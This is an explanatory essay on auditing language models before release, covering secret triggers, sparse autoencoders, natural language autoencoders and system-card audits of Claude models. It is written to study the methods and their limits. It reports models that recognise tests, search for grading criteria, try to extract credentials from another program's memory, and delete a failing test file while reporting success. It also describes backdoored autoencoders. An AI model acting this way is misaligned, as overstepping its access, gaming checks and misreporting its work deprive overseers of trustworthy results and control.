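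Developers can bring tests closer to real use by sampling real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model this way. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, this method predicted the later rate better than deliberately challenging prompts did. As Eshra and colleagues note, such direct estimates lose precision when a behavior is rare enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to the much larger number of queries a deployed model will receive, assuming that past queries resemble future ones.

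A secret trigger breaks that assumption, and it may also make a staged search fail, because such a search needs inputs that come closer and closer to producing the behavior. If a trigger works like a password, a nearly correct phrase may have no more effect than a random one. Gaperon's backdoor usually responds to its three words in other orders too, but a search would still have to find the words.

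Wu and Hilton hope that methods that do not search for inputs can eventually help detect hidden triggers. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a seemingly random string. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but estimating the string's probability is easy because the outputs behave as if they were random. To test for deceptive alignment, they suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give every possible input some small probability, and a definition of catastrophe too strict for a model to meet by accident. An estimated probability of catastrophe well above zero would then be a warning, even if nobody had found the trigger.

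ARC has made this its main goal. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out a plan to understand neural networks well enough to predict their average outputs more accurately than random sampling can. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks averages, correlations and some higher-order patterns.

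In one test, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Taking that many samples is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695, but the method had a typical error of under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

The networks in this test had never been trained, so they contained no learned behavior and no trigger. Training gives the weights structure that the calculation does not account for, and an attacker could add more structure. Wu and colleagues leave both cases open and expect a solution to need information about how the weights were produced. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model would not have that information.

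## Audits of Claude models before release in 2025 and 2026

Developers release models without proof that they are safe, so they rely on weaker evidence. Anthropic publishes a system card for each major Claude model, describing its tests and conclusions. Since 2025, some of these cards have included evidence from SAEs and other interpretable replacements. The auditors used this evidence mainly to answer specific questions, such as why a model had behaved oddly or whether it recognized that it was being tested.

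### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely misbehaved in Anthropic's tests, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests, its results don't reliably predict how it will behave in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well for this reason.

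Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other saved versions. The researchers then measured which features became more active between an early version and the final model. On scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity increased most. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase there.

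To find out whether such features affected behavior, the researchers inhibited them in the original model by steering in the opposite direction at every token. They tried ten SAE features and four directions that required no SAE. Each of these four was the difference in activations between two prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. The results for 100 scenarios were as follows:

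| Condition | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Over 80% | 0% |
| One of the 14 suspected directions inhibited | Fewer in every case | At most 8 to 9%, usually 5% or less |
| One of ten random SAE features perturbed | Slightly fewer | 0% |

The random features are an important control, because a strong enough push in any direction might make a model misbehave. They had the same length as the suspected SAE features but not the same length as the four prompt-based directions, so they are a weaker control for those directions. The researchers adjusted the steering strength to produce the largest visible effect without garbling the answers. A rate of 1 or 2 percent means one or two scenarios, which is weak evidence, but the highest rates are hard to dismiss.

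Inhibiting the features raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but had no effect in scenarios about financial crime. The researchers also examined an earlier version of the model without steering it. Among its answers that did not mention a test, the features' activity only weakly predicted which were misaligned.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on recognizing tests, but not that the model was secretly misaligned. It called for more realistic tests. Even under the most effective inhibition of test awareness, the model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 percent of the 100 scenarios. Recognizing a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles. The researchers also could not rule out that some of the directions they inhibited combined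 test awareness with good behavior, so that inhibiting them weakened both.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Someone has to interpret an SAE feature before it is useful. In 2026, Anthropic added a tool that describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models, an activation verbalizer that turns an activation into text and an activation reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. A training step works like this:

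1. Take the audited model's activation h at one layer and one token.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word's vector. The verbalizer has the same architecture as the audited model, and it writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. Give the reconstructor z but not h. The reconstructor is a copy of the audited model that stops at the layer h came from, and it produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Use the error ‖h − ĥ‖² to train both models.

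The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because h is the correct answer. The verbalizer's output is a sample of words, which has no gradient, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In essence, its reward for a text z is

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

A verbalizer writes nonsense if it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's written guesses about what a language model would be representing at the end of a passage. After this stage, the NLA explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 percent, and a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

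### Why good reconstruction does not ensure a true description

The training error measures the difference between h and ĥ, not whether z is true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "dogs" whenever an activation represents contracts and "cats" whenever it represents poetry. A reconstructor that has learned this code can rebuild every activation perfectly, even though the descriptions are always false.

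*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that came close to this. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70 percent of the variance and the second 68 percent. Yet when another Claude model compared the second NLA's claims with the original text, it rated only 0.7 percent of them plausible, up from 0.08 percent before reinforcement learning. In the first NLA, the plausible share fell from 21 to 7.6 percent.

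A few correct words may be enough for reconstruction. Even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which concerns the last token, still explained 67 percent of the variance.

Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably more accurate. About 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of its claims about names and 24 percent about details. But it explained only 61 percent of the variance, less than either of the small NLAs, so an auditor who chose between these tools by reconstruction alone would have picked a less accurate one.

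Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor does not depend on the exact wording. However, the code in the example above would still work in French, because "chiens" could stand for contracts just as "dogs" does. The test therefore can't rule out descriptions that are consistently false.

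Other tests checked more directly whether the descriptions were true. On five tasks where the researchers could predict what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though on one task the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and distrust details.

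These checks on individual claims concern the text that the model was reading, which anyone can look up. No one can look up what a model believes about its situation. To test a claim of that kind, the researchers edit the description and measure the effect on the original model. If z is the original description and z′ the edited one, they compute

Δ = ĥ(z′) − ĥ(z)

and add a multiple of Δ to the model's activation.

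In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the result at a single token, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. This is good evidence that the model was using what the NLA had described. But the behavior was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version.

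### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Auditors investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

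The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is unusually strong confirmation, because the faulty data exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate.

A model's unspoken belief that it is being tested is harder to confirm. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 did not do so, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

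To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. Even if only one description in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as test-aware because of those errors alone.

For comparison, the researchers therefore also applied the rule to 50 transcripts of real coding work. It flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the rule flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on seven of these the model never mentioned a test in writing. With only 50 comparison transcripts, the true background rate could be as high as about 14 percent, so a result just above 5 percent is weak evidence by itself.

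Stronger evidence comes from changing how much a situation should seem like a test. Steering the model toward test awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but a rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 20 percent of the time.

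The NLA also missed some suspicions that the model wrote down, since in the blackmail test the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected it. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. If 20 of 5,000 tokens revealed the suspicion, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 82 percent of the time. But even when the researchers applied the NLA to tokens right next to the written remark, its descriptions did not mention a test.

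### Claude Mythos Preview and a concept its SAEs lacked

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitored SAE features during training. An automated system tracked features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). It flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Another program grouped the transcripts and discarded those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. Researchers reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria.

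The auditors also asked whether the model represented its reckless actions as wrong. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the signed change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. An "unsafe and risky code" feature was active at the time, and an NLA described the attempt as risky.

Steering showed that the feature affected the model's behavior. When the researchers weakened the feature, the model worked on the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched for credentials less often, because it refused more often. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to assume, as the feature's label suggests, that more activity meant more dangerous behavior. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the action as unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it represented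 the action as wrong. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic did report that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

In another case, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens, and they included a worry about being penalized for deleting tests. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the researchers found no SAE feature for graders. They trusted the NLA and suggested that the SAEs might have been too small to learn the concept.

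If the researchers had used only SAEs, they would have found the rule-breaking but no sign of reasoning about a grader. The NLA's evidence is incomplete too, because the researchers did not test whether the reasoning about a grader affected the model's actions. The system prompt also mentioned a reward for passing tests, which could have prompted some of the references to grading.

The tools also disagreed about test awareness. In simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior, the model showed awareness of a test in 7.6 percent of its turns, usually without writing it down. The rate in real coding work was about 0.3 percent. But a linear probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA about which turns showed it.

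### What a clean result would have to establish

The SAE for Sonnet 4.5 may have lacked thousands of concepts, but this hardly weakens the positive finding, because the researchers tested that finding on the model itself. When an audit finds nothing, researchers have no feature to inhibit or description to edit as a test, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much of the model the replacement covers.

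A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In November 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for more dangerous future models, and one of them relied on interpretability. Suppose a developer argues that a model is not planning sabotage because auditors looked inside it and found no such plans. The developer would have to show at least that:

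- the audit included inputs on which the model would plan sabotage if it were disposed to
- the stand-in represents such plans
- the auditors examined the layers and tokens where the plans would appear
- they would have recognized a plan when they saw one

If each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the audit would find a real plan only about 41 percent of the time. With a secret trigger, the first condition would almost certainly fail.

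The first condition is becoming harder to meet even without a trigger. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has affected its behavior only modestly so far. A model that can distinguish the two could form a plan in real use that it never forms in an audit.

The stand-in may also be unable to express what an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a backdoored model might be unable to put its trigger into words, so an NLA could miss a trigger that other methods would detect. Auditors should also check any dictionary obtained from others for tampering. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered SAEs so that an otherwise unchanged model inserted code of an attacker's choice.

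The results also depend on which layers and tokens auditors choose. When the researchers applied NLAs to the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku from the hidden-objective game, the descriptions from a layer just before the middle mentioned reward-model biases. Those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the objective behind them. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to choose which parts to describe.

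### How much confidence the tools deserve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could make people much better at setting bounds on a model's possible errors. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, cites a ChatGPT update in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. The update made the model extremely flattering, and this became apparent only when users reported it after release. The example shows that ordinary testing can fail, but not that examining the model's internals would have revealed the problem.

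The strongest evidence for greater confidence comes from the same altered Haiku. In the original game, the auditors who succeeded relied heavily on the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent an NLA trained only on generic text, without the invented documents about reward models. The agent could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and found descriptions attributing the chocolate to known reward-model biases. An SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help, which fits the weak results for SAEs in AuditBench.

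The NLA could do this because it started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained that model's knowledge of the invented study. An auditor with a suspect model's weights and enough computing power could do the same. This is an advance over a dictionary that has to learn each concept from its own training text.

The experimental setup favored the NLA in some ways. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for the objective, and they had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The objective was also active in nearly every chat, so the agent did not have to find a rare behavior. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, the NLA gave no further benefit.

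Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists among the critiques of the field. He did not give up on interpretability, but in December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and toward practical safety problems on which they could measure progress.

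*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the work on Claude Sonnet's test awareness as a case where simple steering did better than complex methods. The system card only partly supports this. In longer simulated conversations, inhibiting either the SAE feature for fake content or a simple fictional-versus-real direction increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The simple direction was easier to obtain, but researchers had to think of the distinction beforehand, whereas they found the SAE feature by looking for what had changed during training.

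Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also wrote that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may reveal fewer problems in future.

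Such monitors are worth using as an extra safeguard even if they miss a lot. If a monitor catches half of the incidents that other safeguards miss, it halves the number that go unnoticed, but as the only safeguard it would miss half of all incidents.
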